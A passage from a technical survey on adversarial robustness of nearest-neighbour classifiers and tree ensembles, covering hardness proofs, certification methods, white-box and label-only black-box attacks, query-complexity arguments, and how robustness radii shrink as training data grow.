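The proof starts from the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a graph has q nodes that are all connected to one another. Barceló and colleagues turn each node into a vector at distance α from the origin. The vectors of two connected nodes are also α apart, and those of unconnected nodes are slightly farther apart. The input is the origin, where q training points of its current class nearly coincide, and the classifier is (2q − 1)-NN.

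To change the label, the attacker must get at least as close to q of the node vectors as to the origin. If three nodes form a clique, their vectors and the origin are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and moving to its centre takes a change of about 0.61α. If two of the three are not connected, the vectors are spread more widely and the change must be longer. Anyone who can compute the radius can therefore tell whether the network has a clique.

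**k-NN with ℓ1 distance.** This problem is already hard for 1-NN with one training point per class. The proof uses a version of the knapsack problem in which each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to decide whether some selection within a weight limit has at least half the total value.

In a small example, three items have weights 2, 3 and 4 and values 3, 4 and 5. The input is the origin, which is closer to h = (1.7, 2.6, 3.5) than to g = (2, 3, 4), and h and g belong to different classes. Moving the first coordinate from 0 to 1.7 brings the input closer to both points by the same amount. Only moving it from 1.7 to 2 brings the input closer to g and farther from h. Each coordinate works like an item because the attacker must move it by almost the item's full weight before gaining anything, and the gain is proportional to the item's value.

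The three final stretches have lengths 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the attacker has to cover 0.6, half their total length. The smallest change that does this is 4.9, which covers the first stretch and three quarters of the second. This rounds up to 5, the weight of the lightest selection with at least half the value. For larger k, the proof adds (k − 1)/2 nearby points to each class. The votes of these added points cancel, so g and h decide the label.

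Knapsack problems are easy when the weights or values are small whole numbers, so this proof doesn't show that the problem is hard for two images with 256 grey levels.

**k-NN with Hamming distance.** Every coordinate is 0 or 1, so the hardness can't come from large numbers. The proof uses vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of nodes that touches every connection in a network. The input has one coordinate per node plus two extra coordinates, all set to 1. Each connection becomes a training point of class A, with 1s at its two end nodes and in the first extra coordinate. For 1-NN, class B has a single training point, with a 1 only in the second extra coordinate.

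Initially, the input is two positions closer to every A point than to the B point. Changing a coordinate from 1 to 0 moves the input one position closer to B. It also moves the input away from the A points that have a one there and closer to the other A points, so B gains only on the A points that have a one there. Changing the first extra coordinate creates a tie with every A point. To break all the ties, the attacker then has to change at least one node of every connection. In a triangle this takes two nodes, so the label changes after three flips, counting the extra coordinate.

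For larger k, B can win even if (k − 1)/2 of the A points stay closer. The problem remains hard because finding a set of nodes with only a fixed number of connections missing between them is also NP-complete.

Finding an adversarial example for a tree ensemble can be as hard as solving a logical puzzle in which many clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", must all be true. A tree of depth 3 can check one clause, outputting 0 if it is true and −1 if it is false. If one more tree always outputs ½, the ensemble's total is positive only when every clause is true. Finding any positive input, at any distance, then solves the puzzle.

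A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so it has two linear parts. A network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns of active units, and its scores are linear within each pattern. A ReLU network can also check clauses, using additional units to penalise inputs strictly between 0 and 1.

### The classifier's distance and the attacker's norm

The ℓ1 result is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theorem, which gives an exact attack for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ that takes polynomial time for fixed k. Yang and colleagues use these norms to measure the attacker's change. They define k-NN for any ℓp distance, but their proof that its pieces have flat sides assumes Euclidean neighbours. Barceló and colleagues use ℓ1 both to pick the neighbours and to measure the change. Finding the smallest ℓ1 change that fools a Euclidean 1-NN classifier therefore still takes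 only polynomial time.

When the classifier uses ℓ1 distance, its bisectors bend. The ℓ1 bisector of a₂ = (4, 0) and b = (2, 4) runs horizontally at height 1 until x₁ = 2, rises diagonally to (4, 3), then continues horizontally at height 3. The points (3, 2) and (5, 3) both lie on it, but their midpoint, (4, 2.5), is closer to a₂, so b's side is not convex.

One could cut the space further until every part of the bisector is flat. In each of the d features, the input can lie below both training points, between them, or above both, which gives up to 3^d combinations. The number of regions can then grow exponentially with the number of features, even with two training points.

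### Bounds for more than one neighbour

Wang and colleagues extended their bisector certificate from 1-NN to larger odd k without searching through sets of neighbours. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, the input z has the label A, and h = (k + 1)/2 votes make a majority. For B to win at a perturbed input, h of the B points must each be closer to that input than all but h − 1 of the A points.

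For one such point bⱼ, the attacker's change has to reach all but h − 1 of the bisectors between bⱼ and the A points, so its length is at least Dⱼ, the h-th largest distance from z to these bisectors. (A bisector counts as distance zero if z is already on bⱼ's side.) Since h different B points must meet the condition, the radius is at least the h-th smallest Dⱼ.

In the four-point example with k = 3, h is 2. The bisectors of b are at distances 1 and 0.447 from z, so its D is 0.447. Both bisectors of b′ are at distance 2, so its D is 2. The second smallest D is therefore 2, which in this case is the exact radius. The calculation takes about the same time for any k. It also works with more than two classes if we treat all labels other than A as one class.

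Wang and colleagues get an upper bound from a greedy attack. It picks h nearby points of another class and solves a quadratic program for the nearest input that is closer to all of them than to any A point. It then drops h − 1 of the A points with positive dual variables, which are the ones limiting the solution, and solves again. With b and b′ at z, the first solution is (2, 2), at distance 2.83. Dropping either a₁ or a₂ reduces the distance to 2.

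They tested both bounds on 100 correctly classified MNIST images of the digits 0 and 8:

| k | Certificate, mean ℓ2 | Greedy attack, mean ℓ2 | Attack relative to certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 1.55 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 1.66 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 1.73 |

Wang and colleagues call the bounds tight, which fits k = 1 much better than k = 9, where the mean radius could be anywhere from 2.183 to 3.786. The attack's distances rise with k while the certificates fall slightly, so these results don't show whether a larger k makes the classifier more robust. The certificate is weak because it treats each bisector separately, although a single change must get past many of them together. The attack is weak because it covers only a few of the possible sets of neighbours.

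### Following a slope or crossing cells

Gradient-based search avoids listing neighbour sets altogether. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* replaces the vote with a smooth enough function of the distances from the altered input to m selected training points, called guide samples:

minimise Σ max{ wᵢ(‖gᵢ − (x + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0 } + c‖δ‖²

Half of the guide samples gᵢ come from another class and have wᵢ = 1, so each adds a penalty when it is farther than η from the altered input. The other half come from the current class and have wᵢ = −1, so each adds a penalty when it is closer than η. Here η is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. The small number Δ prevents ties, and a binary search chooses c to balance success against the length of the change.

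An earlier version of the attack fixed η and the guide samples at the start, but these became unsuitable as the input moved. The new version updates them during the search. It also restarts from nearby training points of other classes, which helps when the search gets stuck.

The paper compares this method with the region-based attack on full-size MNIST images of 3s and 5s, with 1,000 training images per digit. At k = 1, the exact attack took about 30 hours and gave a mean ℓ2 radius of 2.475. The gradient search took five minutes and gave 2.748, which is 11% too high. At k = 5, the approximate region-based attack took 44 hours and gave 3.247, while the gradient search took five minutes and gave 3.091. The approximate attack, which searched about 50 pieces, had therefore missed closer adversarial examples. The gradient search's result is also only an upper bound.

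*AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gets a gradient differently, by training a small neural network to imitate the share of votes that each class receives. It then attacks the original classifier by following the network's gradient. The attack works only as well as the network matches the classifier's real borders.

Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, return to a geometric search. It starts in the piece that contains the input and expands outwards through neighbouring pieces until it finds one with a different label. Crossing a border between two pieces normally swaps one of the k nearest neighbours for another training point. In the four-point example, crossing x₁ = 2 from z swaps a₁ for b′ and changes the label to B at distance 2. The search can skip pieces farther out,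 but in high dimensions there can be very many pieces close to the input.

### Proving that a label is stable

The triangle bound for 1-NN extends to larger k, and it stays easy to compute even for distances where the exact radius is NP-hard to find. *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* (Sumiya, 2026) uses the gap between the distances to the k-th and (k + 1)-st nearest points. If the input and the training points each move by less than a quarter of this gap, the set of k nearest neighbours stays the same. If only the input moves, the limit is half the gap, as for 1-NN.

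At z with k = 3, the third and fourth distances are 4.472 and 5.657, and half the gap between them certifies changes of up to 0.592. Comparing the classes directly certifies a larger change, since the label depends on which class reaches two votes first. The second-nearest A point is 4 away and the second-nearest B point is 5.657 away, so half the gap is 0.828. Both numbers are well below the true radius of 2. In the knapsack example, half the gap is only 0.6, compared with a radius of 4.9.

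Abstract interpretation runs the classifier on a whole set of inputs at once. *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation* (2024) does this for k-NN. It represents the set either by an interval for each feature or by zonotopes, shapes that can also represent linear relations between features. If the analysis finds only one possible label for the whole set, the label is certainly stable. If it finds several, the calculation may be too coarse to rule out all but one.

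The three-point example shows how this happens for 1-NN. If each coordinate of z varies by up to r, the squared distance to a₁ is at most r² + (4 + r)², and the squared distance to b is at least (2 − r)² + (4 − r)². The first bound is smaller than the second only for r below 0.2, while the true ℓ∞ radius is 1. The interval bounds are this loose because they are computed separately, so the input can be in one place for the distance to a₁ and in another for the distance to b. Subtracting the squared distance to a₁ from the squared distance to b before applying the limits gives 4 − 4x₁, which stays positive for every r below 1.

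*Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) removes this kind of error with a sound and complete certifier. It divides the input space into hypercubes and uses a graph to track which training points can be closer than others. The algorithm collects every label that can occur within the allowed changes, and the classification is stable exactly when there is only one such label (Shakeel, 2025, *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*). The certifier verified more than 90% of samples as robust on seven data sets, but that percentage depends on how large a change the test allows, so it doesn't by itself show that k-NN is robust. An exact algorithm may still take exponential time in the worst case, so completeness doesn't contradict the hardness results.

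### Handing the search to a solver

Integer programming expresses the whole search as one optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (2023) gives such a model for k-NN. Each training point has a variable that is 1 if the point is among the k nearest and 0 otherwise. Another variable is the radius of a ball around the altered input that contains exactly these k points. The model uses n yes/no variables instead of a separate problem for each of the n-choose-k sets. The solver still has to search through combinations, but it can rule out many at once when a partial choice already requires too large a change to the input.

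Barceló and colleagues tested solvers on 1-NN, including the cases they had proved NP-complete. For ℓ1 distance, they used a mixed-integer program by Contardo and colleagues (2024). For 0/1 inputs, they compared an integer quadratic program with a new encoding for a SAT solver, which searches for true/false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions.

The SAT encoding relies on the fact that, in Hamming distance, an input is closer to o than to s exactly when it agrees with o in more than half of the positions where o and s differ. Each training point o of the other class gets a variable that represents o being the nearest point. If that variable is true, this condition must hold for every training point s of the current class. The encoding therefore has one condition for each pair of differently labelled training points. A binary search over the allowed number of flips then finds the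 smallest change.

With hundreds of features and up to about a thousand training points, the solvers found explanations in under two minutes on a laptop. The integer program scaled much better than the SAT encoding, although it ran on eight threads and the SAT solver on one. The training sets were far smaller than the full MNIST set, and the 0/1 data in the timing comparison were random. Unless P = NP, no algorithm for an NP-complete problem is fast on every case, but solvers can still be fast on many practical cases.

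## What the attacker knows: white-box and black-box threat models

The exact methods need every training point for k-NN and every threshold for trees, and a real attacker may have neither. A threat model is a list of assumptions about what an attacker knows in advance, their access to the running classifier, their goal, and their budget. The goal may be any change of label (an untargeted attack) or a change to one chosen label (a targeted attack). The budget can limit the size of the change, the number of queries, or both.

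A white-box attacker knows the classifier completely. For a neural network, this means its architecture and weights. For k-NN, it means the labeled training set, k, the distance function and the tie-breaking rule. With this information, the attacker can run their own copy of the classifier. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

The robustness radius is the same under white-box and black-box threat models. At z in the three-point example, the 1-NN radius is √2 whether or not the attacker knows where a₁, a₂ and b are. Hiding these training points makes the tip at (1, 1) harder to find but doesn't move it. The attacker's knowledge and access only affect how close to the radius an attack can get.

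The attacker's goal, as distinct from the attacker's knowledge, also affects how far an input must move, because the closest input with a chosen label may be farther away than the closest input with any wrong label. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) ran the same white-box attack on an MNIST network with both goals. The mean ℓ2 distance was 0.99 for any wrong label and 1.42 for a chosen one.

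### Grades of black-box access

Black-box attackers differ greatly in what they know. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorts them by the feedback the attacker gets and the data the attacker starts with.

| What the attacker sees | Example | Usual approach |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | A model in a sealed hardware enclave on the attacker's own computer | Estimate the slope of a score from small test changes |
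| Scores for the top few labels | A commercial image-labelling service | Adapt an attack that uses all the scores |
| Only the predicted label | A face-recognition system that answers "match" or "no match" | Search for the decision boundary |
| Nothing before the final attempt | A malware filter that the attacker cannot query | Attack a substitute model and submit the result |

A service may also limit the number of queries or charge for each one, and thousands of near-identical images may look suspicious.

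The best possible attack can't get worse with more feedback, because the attacker can ignore the extra information. But actual attacks that use more feedback sometimes do worse than those that use less. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to the case where the attacker sees only the top label and its score, and an existing attack that used only the label mostly did better.

For k-NN, seeing scores helps an attacker little more than seeing labels. The natural score of a class is its share of the votes, which for k = 3 can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. A small test change to the input usually leaves the score unchanged, so the estimated slope is zero.

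### Searching with labels only

An attacker who sees only labels can still tell which side of the boundary a point is on. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) used this to build the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that already has a different label, such as random static, and moves towards the original in small steps. Each step combines a random sideways move, which keeps the distance to the original the same, with a short move towards the original. If the label changes back, the attack discards the move and tries another. It also adjusts the length of the sideways moves so that about half of them keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the moves are too long for the boundary to be approximately flat over that distance.

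On ResNet-50, a standard network for photographs, the Boundary Attack's typical ℓ2 distance was about 15% greater than that of the better of two strong gradient attacks. But the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image, while that gradient attack needed only about 44 forward or backward passes through the network.

Cheng and colleagues search over directions instead of points. They define g(θ) as the distance from x to the first point with a different label in direction θ. The radius is the smallest value of g over all directions. To compute g(θ), the attacker finds one point in that direction with the original label and one with a new label, then repeatedly bisects the interval between them. Ten queries shrink the interval about a thousandfold.

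The label jumps at the boundary, but g usually changes gradually as the direction turns. At z under 1-NN, it takes these values:

| Direction from z | First point labelled B | g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), towards b | (1, 2) | 2.236 |
| (1, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) | 1.803 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.414 |
| (1.5, 1) | (3, 2) | 3.606 |
| (−1, 1) | none | ∞ |

An attacker who starts in the direction of b can therefore tell that turning to the right helps. The algorithm nudges θ in 20 random directions, measures how much g changes for each, and averages the results to estimate the gradient of g. It then turns θ in the direction that lowers g. This works even though the classifier itself has no gradient.

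The search can stop at an adversarial example that isn't the closest. Suppose the example had another B point at (0, −8). The point z would still have label A and radius √2. But an attacker who started toward the new point would end up at (−1.2, −2.4), at distance 2.68, where every small turn makes g larger. Cheng and colleagues prove that if g is smooth, their method takes a number of steps proportional to the dimension to reach a point where the slope of g is nearly zero. That point may not give the closest adversarial example. For 1-NN, g is also often not smooth. At z, its lowest point is a sharp corner.

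In their tests on ordinary neural networks, the search came close to a white-box attack on small images, but less so on large ones:

| Data | Queries per image | Label-only search, mean ℓ2 | White-box attack, mean ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 126,486 | 1.011 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | 133,662 | 0.145 | 0.101 |
| ImageNet | 237,342 | 3.112 | 1.937 |

The same search works on boosted trees, which have no gradient for a white-box attacker to follow either. On an MNIST ensemble with 98.1% accuracy, the mean distance was 0.611 after about 5,000 queries and 0.551 after about 32,000. An attacker who accepts an 11% larger change needs only about one sixth as many queries.

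Later methods use fewer queries for each comparison. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, point out that an attacker can tell which of two directions is better without measuring g for either, by finding one distance at which only one of them changes the label. At distance 1.8 from z, for instance, direction (1, 1) gives B and direction (1, 2) still gives A, so two queries show that (1, 1) is better. ADBA needs four queries on average.

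### Why slopes and substitutes do poorly on k-NN

Because k-NN has no gradient to follow, an attacker may build a substitute model that has one, attack the substitute, and submit the result to the real classifier. Such transfer attacks often work between neural networks. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested 98 pairs of transfer methods on photographs, and the best pair succeeded against the target networks 78.5% of the time.

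Yang and colleagues note that adversarial examples made for parametric models fail to transfer to local classifiers. The three-point example suggests why. The substitute could be the line that separates the two classes with the widest margin, x₁ + x₂ = 5. This line classifies all three training points and z the same way 1-NN does.

The closest point to b on this line is (1.5, 3.5), at distance 0.71. A step just past it changes the substitute's label, but 1-NN still outputs B, because the real boundary is 1 away in a different direction. The closest point to z on the line is (2.5, 2.5). Here the attack transfers, but at distance 3.54, which is 2.5 times z's robustness radius. The substitute agrees with 1-NN on the data, but its boundary is in a different place, and the size of the smallest change that alters the label depends on exactly where the boundary is.

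A substitute built from the training set itself can have the same problem. For example, in the kernel substitute, the smoothed version of 1-NN from the 2019 measurements, many distant points can outvote the nearest one if the weights fall slowly with distance.

### Four attacks on nine data sets

Yang and colleagues compared attacks on nine two-class data sets, with all features scaled between 0 and 1. The direct attack moves the input towards the centre of the k nearest training points of the other class. Both this attack and the kernel attack are white-box because they use the training set. The black-box attack is Cheng and colleagues' search. The exact columns come from the region-based attack. All figures are mean ℓ∞ distances, so lower is better for the attacker.

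| Data set | 1-NN, direct | 1-NN, kernel | 1-NN, black-box | 1-NN, exact | Tree, black-box | Tree, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 0.442 | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.151 | 0.139 | 0.070 |
| cancer | 0.223 | 0.358 | 0.364 | 0.137 | 0.334 | 0.255 |
| covtype | 0.130 | 0.246 | 0.199 | 0.066 | 0.083 | 0.051 |
| diabetes | 0.074 | 0.165 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.133 | 0.085 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 or 6 | 0.080 | 0.187 | 0.140 | 0.029 | 0.134 | 0.079 |
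| Fashion-MNIST, 3 or 5 | 0.187 | 0.259 | 0.244 | 0.075 | 0.185 | 0.115 |
| fourclass | 0.109 | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.090 | 0.197 | 0.137 |
| halfmoon | 0.070 | 0.102 | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.148 | 0.085 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 0.161 | 0.262 | 0.251 | 0.070 | 0.171 | 0.123 |

For 1-NN, the black-box distances were 1.4 to 4.8 times the exact radius. The smallest gap was on fourclass, which has only two features. Cheng and colleagues tested their search in ℓ2, so it may do somewhat better in that norm.

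The black-box attack used only labels, yet it beat the kernel attack, which used the training set, on seven of the nine data sets. One likely reason is the scaling. With weights of e^(−t²), training points at squared distances of 0.5 and 1 get weights of 0.61 and 0.37, which are too similar for the nearest point to decide the vote. On full-size MNIST images, where distances are much larger, the same kind of substitute had come much closer to the exact radius.

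For 3-NN, the approximate region-based attack found the smallest changes on all nine data sets. For random forests, it did better than the black-box attack on five data sets and worse on three. On the ninth, MNIST, both means round to 0.250, though Yang and colleagues count it as a win for the black-box attack. Without exact figures for forests, the comparison doesn't show how far either attack is from the true radius.

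An attacker with white-box access to a forest gains more by making better use of its structure. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, search combinations of one leaf per tree for a combination that changes the label and lies close to the input. On forests and boosted ensembles with up to hundreds of trees, they found smaller changes, measured in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, than label-only attacks did. The method could also be thousands of times faster than mixed-integer programming but, unlike mixed-integer programming, it doesn't prove that its answer is the closest.

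### What a weak attack does to a robustness claim

The inexact attacks in the table all overestimate the radius. If the error were the same for every classifier, comparisons would survive it. The table shows that they don't. On MNIST, the black-box attack needs larger changes to fool 1-NN than to fool the decision tree (0.251 against 0.171), so 1-NN looks more robust. The exact radii have the opposite order, 0.070 against 0.123. The same reversal happens on cancer and on both Fashion-MNIST tasks. In these four cases, the attack was worse at finding the 1-NN boundary, and a tester would have mistaken this for robustness. (Each classifier has its own 100 test inputs, which adds some noise to the comparison.)

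A defence can make gradient attacks fail while leaving the network vulnerable. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. But the training had mainly pushed the network's output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient vanished. When other researchers applied the same attacks to the scores the network computes before converting them to probabilities, the success rate returned to almost 100%.

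Brendel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using only the model's predicted labels. The Boundary Attack's typical ℓ2 distance was only 8% greater for the distilled MNIST network than for the ordinary one, and they conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. The evidence is less clear for CIFAR-10, where the distance rose by about 52% but remained very small.

Label-only attacks are thus a useful check on white-box attacks. A white-box attack that does worse than a label-only attack has failed to exploit its access to the model. AutoAttack, which Scionis and colleagues still used in 2026, includes a score-based black-box attack for this reason. For 1-NN and single trees, the exact attack makes such checks unnecessary.

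### Does locality protect against attackers with few queries?

Głuch and Urbanke place white-box and black-box attacks at two ends of a scale, set by how many queries the attacker can make. An attacker with no queries knows nothing about the particular classifier, and one with unlimited queries can learn it completely. They ask how many queries an attacker needs to do nearly as well as a white-box attacker, and argue that 1-NN requires many because its decision boundary depends on local details.

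In one query-based threat model, the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training sample. The attacker queries the classifier's labels for up to q chosen points, then must commit to a single rule that moves every possible input by at most ε. The rule succeeds if the share of inputs it moves into the error region is at least a fraction α of the largest share that any such rule could achieve. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker succeeds with probability at least 1 − κ over the choice of training sample.

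The argument goes as follows:

1. The training sample is random and secret, so from the attacker's point of view the boundary is random too.
2. With two labels, q answers can come out in at most 2^q ways. The attacker therefore ends up with one of at most 2^q rules.
3. Let P be the largest probability, over training samples, that a rule fixed in advance succeeds. The attacker's chance of success is then at most 2^q · P.
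4. This chance has to be at least 1 − κ, so q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).
5. For 1-NN on a suitable task, P shrinks exponentially as the training sample grows, so q has to grow in proportion to the sample.

Głuch and Urbanke prove the bound in step 4 using entropy, which measures how many yes/no questions it takes to identify a random outcome. Counting the rules gives the same formula. If no fixed rule works for more than one training sample in a million, an attacker who has to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries. The first four steps hold for any learning algorithm.

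Step 5 uses locality. In the task with two parallel lines a distance s apart, the attacker can move a point by s/10. Each line has length m, and the training sample has 2m random examples, an average of one per unit of length on each line.

1-NN makes errors where a line has a wide gap between neighbouring training points. If the attacker takes a point in the middle of a gap of width w and moves it s/10 straight towards the other line, it ends up 0.9s from that line and √((w/2)² + (0.1s)²) from the nearest examples of its own class. The label can change only if those examples are at least as far away as the other line, which requires w ≥ 1.79s. The attacker doesn't know where such gaps are, and because gaps in distant parts of the line are practically independent, finding one doesn't help the attacker find the others.

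A rule fixed in advance will suit the gaps in some places and not in others. Over a long line these differences average out, so the rule's total is almost certainly close to its average, which is below what the attacker needs. The probability of an exception falls exponentially with m, so the logarithm in step 4 is proportional to m and the attacker needs at least on the order of m queries.

Głuch and Urbanke contrast this with a linear classifier on the same task. Its boundary is a single straight line, and two points determine a line. The attacker can find two points on the boundary by binary search, and the number of queries doesn't depend on m.

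### How much the theorem covers

The result is correct, but it shows that 1-NN is protected only in a narrow sense. The protection depends on keeping the sample secret. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that an attacker who knew the sample could compute every label without making any queries.

The theorem also requires the attacker to come close to the largest possible error. Głuch and Urbanke's general definition requires only half of it, but their theorem for 1-NN requires a fraction 1 − λ, where λ depends on s. The difference matters because an attacker can exceed half the maximum without making any queries. With s = 2 and randomly scattered training points, moving every point s/10 straight towards the other line puts about 2.3% of inputs in the error region. Even an attacker who knows the sample cannot exceed about 3.2%, so this blind rule achieves more than 70% of the maximum.

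The theorem applies only when s is above a constant that Głuch and Urbanke don't specify. At s = 10, the blind rule still gets more than half of the maximum, but at most about three inputs in 100 million are vulnerable. Getting the last part of the error takes order m queries, because it requires knowing where the individual gaps are.

The attacker needs on the order of m queries in total, but not many per input. The total length of the lines grows with m, so the number of queries per unit of length stays roughly constant. The total is large because the attacker has to deal with the whole distribution at once.

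An attacker who wants to change the label of one given input has a much easier task, because only the labels within s/10 of that input matter. Testing a square grid of points s/100 apart inside this disc takes about 314 queries, whether the training set has a hundred examples or a billion. The grid could miss a very thin sliver of the other region. A finer grid would take more queries, but the increase wouldn't depend on m either. The robustness radius is about attacks on a given point, which Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge as a separate and valid question.

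The grid works because the task has two dimensions. With 784 pixels, the same grid would have far too many points to query, and label-only searches need thousands of queries per image. These numbers are large because the input has many dimensions, and Cheng and colleagues' searches on neural networks also need many queries for this reason. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that 1-NN behaves similarly in higher dimensions but have proved it only in the plane.

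### Relying on secrecy

Keeping the classifier secret has advantages. An attacker who needs 30,000 queries for one image is easy to notice and may have to pay for each query. Deployed systems can also be harder targets than laboratory models. Brendel and colleagues attacked two commercial services that recognise brands and celebrities, using only the name that the service returned. Most images needed larger changes than photographs had needed with research networks, and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise. The attack still succeeded, and most of the altered images were almost impossible to tell from the originals.

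A secret can also help where robustness is impossible. For some tasks, no classifier can be both accurate and robust against an attacker with unlimited resources, but Głuch and Urbanke suggest that defending against attackers with few queries may still be possible. They prove that, under certain conditions, the protection grows with accuracy. If a learning algorithm has ordinary error δ, a share η of inputs is vulnerable, and no point near the data is misclassified with probability above Cδ, the attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. With an error of one in a million, 30% of inputs vulnerable and C = 1, the theorem guarantees only that the attacker needs at least 17 queries, though the true number may be far higher.

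They also describe a defence that adds randomness to any accurate classifier. It forces the attacker to make on the order of D/(ε√d) queries, where D is the distance between the classes and d is the number of features. For images with 784 pixels, √d is 28, so if we ignore the unknown constant, a guarantee of 100 queries would cover only changes 2,800 times smaller than the distance between the classes.

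The main argument against relying on secrecy is that it doesn't remove the adversarial examples. If the secret gets out, the classifier is as fragile as its radii imply, and a query limit that stops current attacks may not stop later ones that need fewer queries. Zheng and colleagues ran 59 black-box attacks on neural networks in 14,950 tests. Label-only attacks improved steadily between 2017 and 2022, succeeding more often and with fewer queries. The most effective one used a substitute network to suggest promising directions and queries to correct them. A defence that blocks pure transfer attacks and limits queries may therefore be weaker against an attacker who combines transfer with queries.

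They also found that images far from the decision boundary took more queries to attack with every method they used. A large radius therefore protects against both black-box and white-box attackers. Keeping the model secret doesn't protect against white-box attackers, because they already have access to it.

Claims about black-box robustness are hard to compare unless they state the whole threat model. Suya and colleagues found papers in which the new attack was given more information than the older attacks it was compared with. In one case, when they gave the older attack the same substitute models, the paper's claim that the new attack was better no longer held. A defender who tests only against a version of an attack that has too little information makes the same mistake and will overestimate the protection.

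For k-NN, the secret is the training data, which is often harder to protect than a password. Every copy of the classifier has to contain the data or something equivalent to it, and a leaked training set is harder to replace than a leaked password. Many training sets are also partly or wholly public. If a 1-NN classifier uses the published MNIST images, anyone who guesses this can download them and compute the exact radius of any input without querying the classifier.

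## How the radius changes as training data grow

More training data usually make a classifier more accurate, but they can also shrink the robustness radius of a nearest-neighbour classifier towards zero. Whether this happens depends largely on whether an input fully determines its label.

### The Bayes optimal classifier

The input often doesn't determine the label. For example, two patients with identical test results may have different illnesses. With two labels, 0 and 1, let η(x) be the probability that an example with input x has label 1. The Bayes optimal classifier outputs 1 where η(x) is at least ½ and 0 elsewhere. No classifier has a lower error, because this one picks the more likely label at every input. It depends only on the distribution of examples. Its robustness radius at x is the distance to the nearest point where the more likely label changes.

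Suppose η, the probability that the label is 1, equals 0.9 throughout some region. The Bayes optimal classifier outputs 1 everywhere in the region and is right 90% of the time. 1-NN outputs the label of the nearest training example, which is also 1 with probability 0.9. With plenty of data, 1-NN is therefore right with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. About one training example in ten has label 0, and 1-NN outputs 0 in the whole Voronoi cell of each one.

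More data make these cells smaller but more numerous, so every input gets closer to one of them. If the region is a square with sides of length 1 and n examples are spread evenly over it, the average distance from an input to the nearest example labelled 0 is about 0.5/√(0.1n). This distance is 0.05 for a thousand examples and 0.005 for a hundred thousand, while the accuracy remains 82%.

### A fixed number of neighbours

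In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that the same thing happens for every fixed k. If η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, η is continuous near x, and the inputs have a probability density, then the probability that the radius at x exceeds any given ε tends to zero as n grows.

The proof places m small, non-overlapping balls within distance ε of x. With enough data, each ball contains at least k training examples, so the k nearest neighbours of its centre all lie inside it. No two centres share a neighbour, so their votes are independent. If η is at least p in all the balls, a given centre has k neighbours labelled 1 with probability at least p^k. The chance that this happens at none of the m centres is at most (1 − p^k)^m, which tends to zero as m grows. The same argument gives a centre whose neighbours all have label 0.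 Whatever label x has, one of these two centres is an adversarial example within ε.

With η = 0.9 and k = 1, 44 balls give a 99% chance that at least one centre gets the label 0. A larger k slows the fall in the radius but doesn't prevent it. The chance that at least five of nine neighbours have label 0 is about 0.0009, compared with 0.1 for a single neighbour. By a rough count, the 1-NN radius falls to 0.05 with a thousand examples in the square, while 9-NN may need as many as a million to reach the same radius.

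The theorem doesn't apply where η is exactly 0 or 1, and Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri show that k-NN is accurate and robust well inside such regions. The theorem is therefore more relevant to predicting loan defaults than to reading clearly written digits.

### How much data the collapse takes

The theorem describes a limit, and in high dimensions getting close to that limit can take a very large amount of data. If the data filled all 784 dimensions of MNIST evenly, having a hundred times more examples would reduce the distance to the nearest example by only 0.6%.

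Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, give a bound on the number of training examples, n, for every classifier that fits all its training labels, including 1-NN. Suppose a share q of the training labels is flipped at random, and N balls of radius r/2 are enough to cover all possible inputs. If n is at least (8N/q) log(2N/δ), then with probability 1 − δ, at least a quarter of inputs have a point within r that the classifier mislabels.

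N is 100 for the unit square in ℓ∞ with r = 0.1. If 10% of labels are flipped and δ = 0.01, the bound then requires about 79,000 examples. For 784 pixels and r = 0.2, N is 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, so the bound is useless for any real training set. The bound can't be improved much without further assumptions. For data spread over a high-dimensional sphere, Paleka and Sanyal construct classifiers that fit exponentially many noisy examples and are still robust at almost every input.

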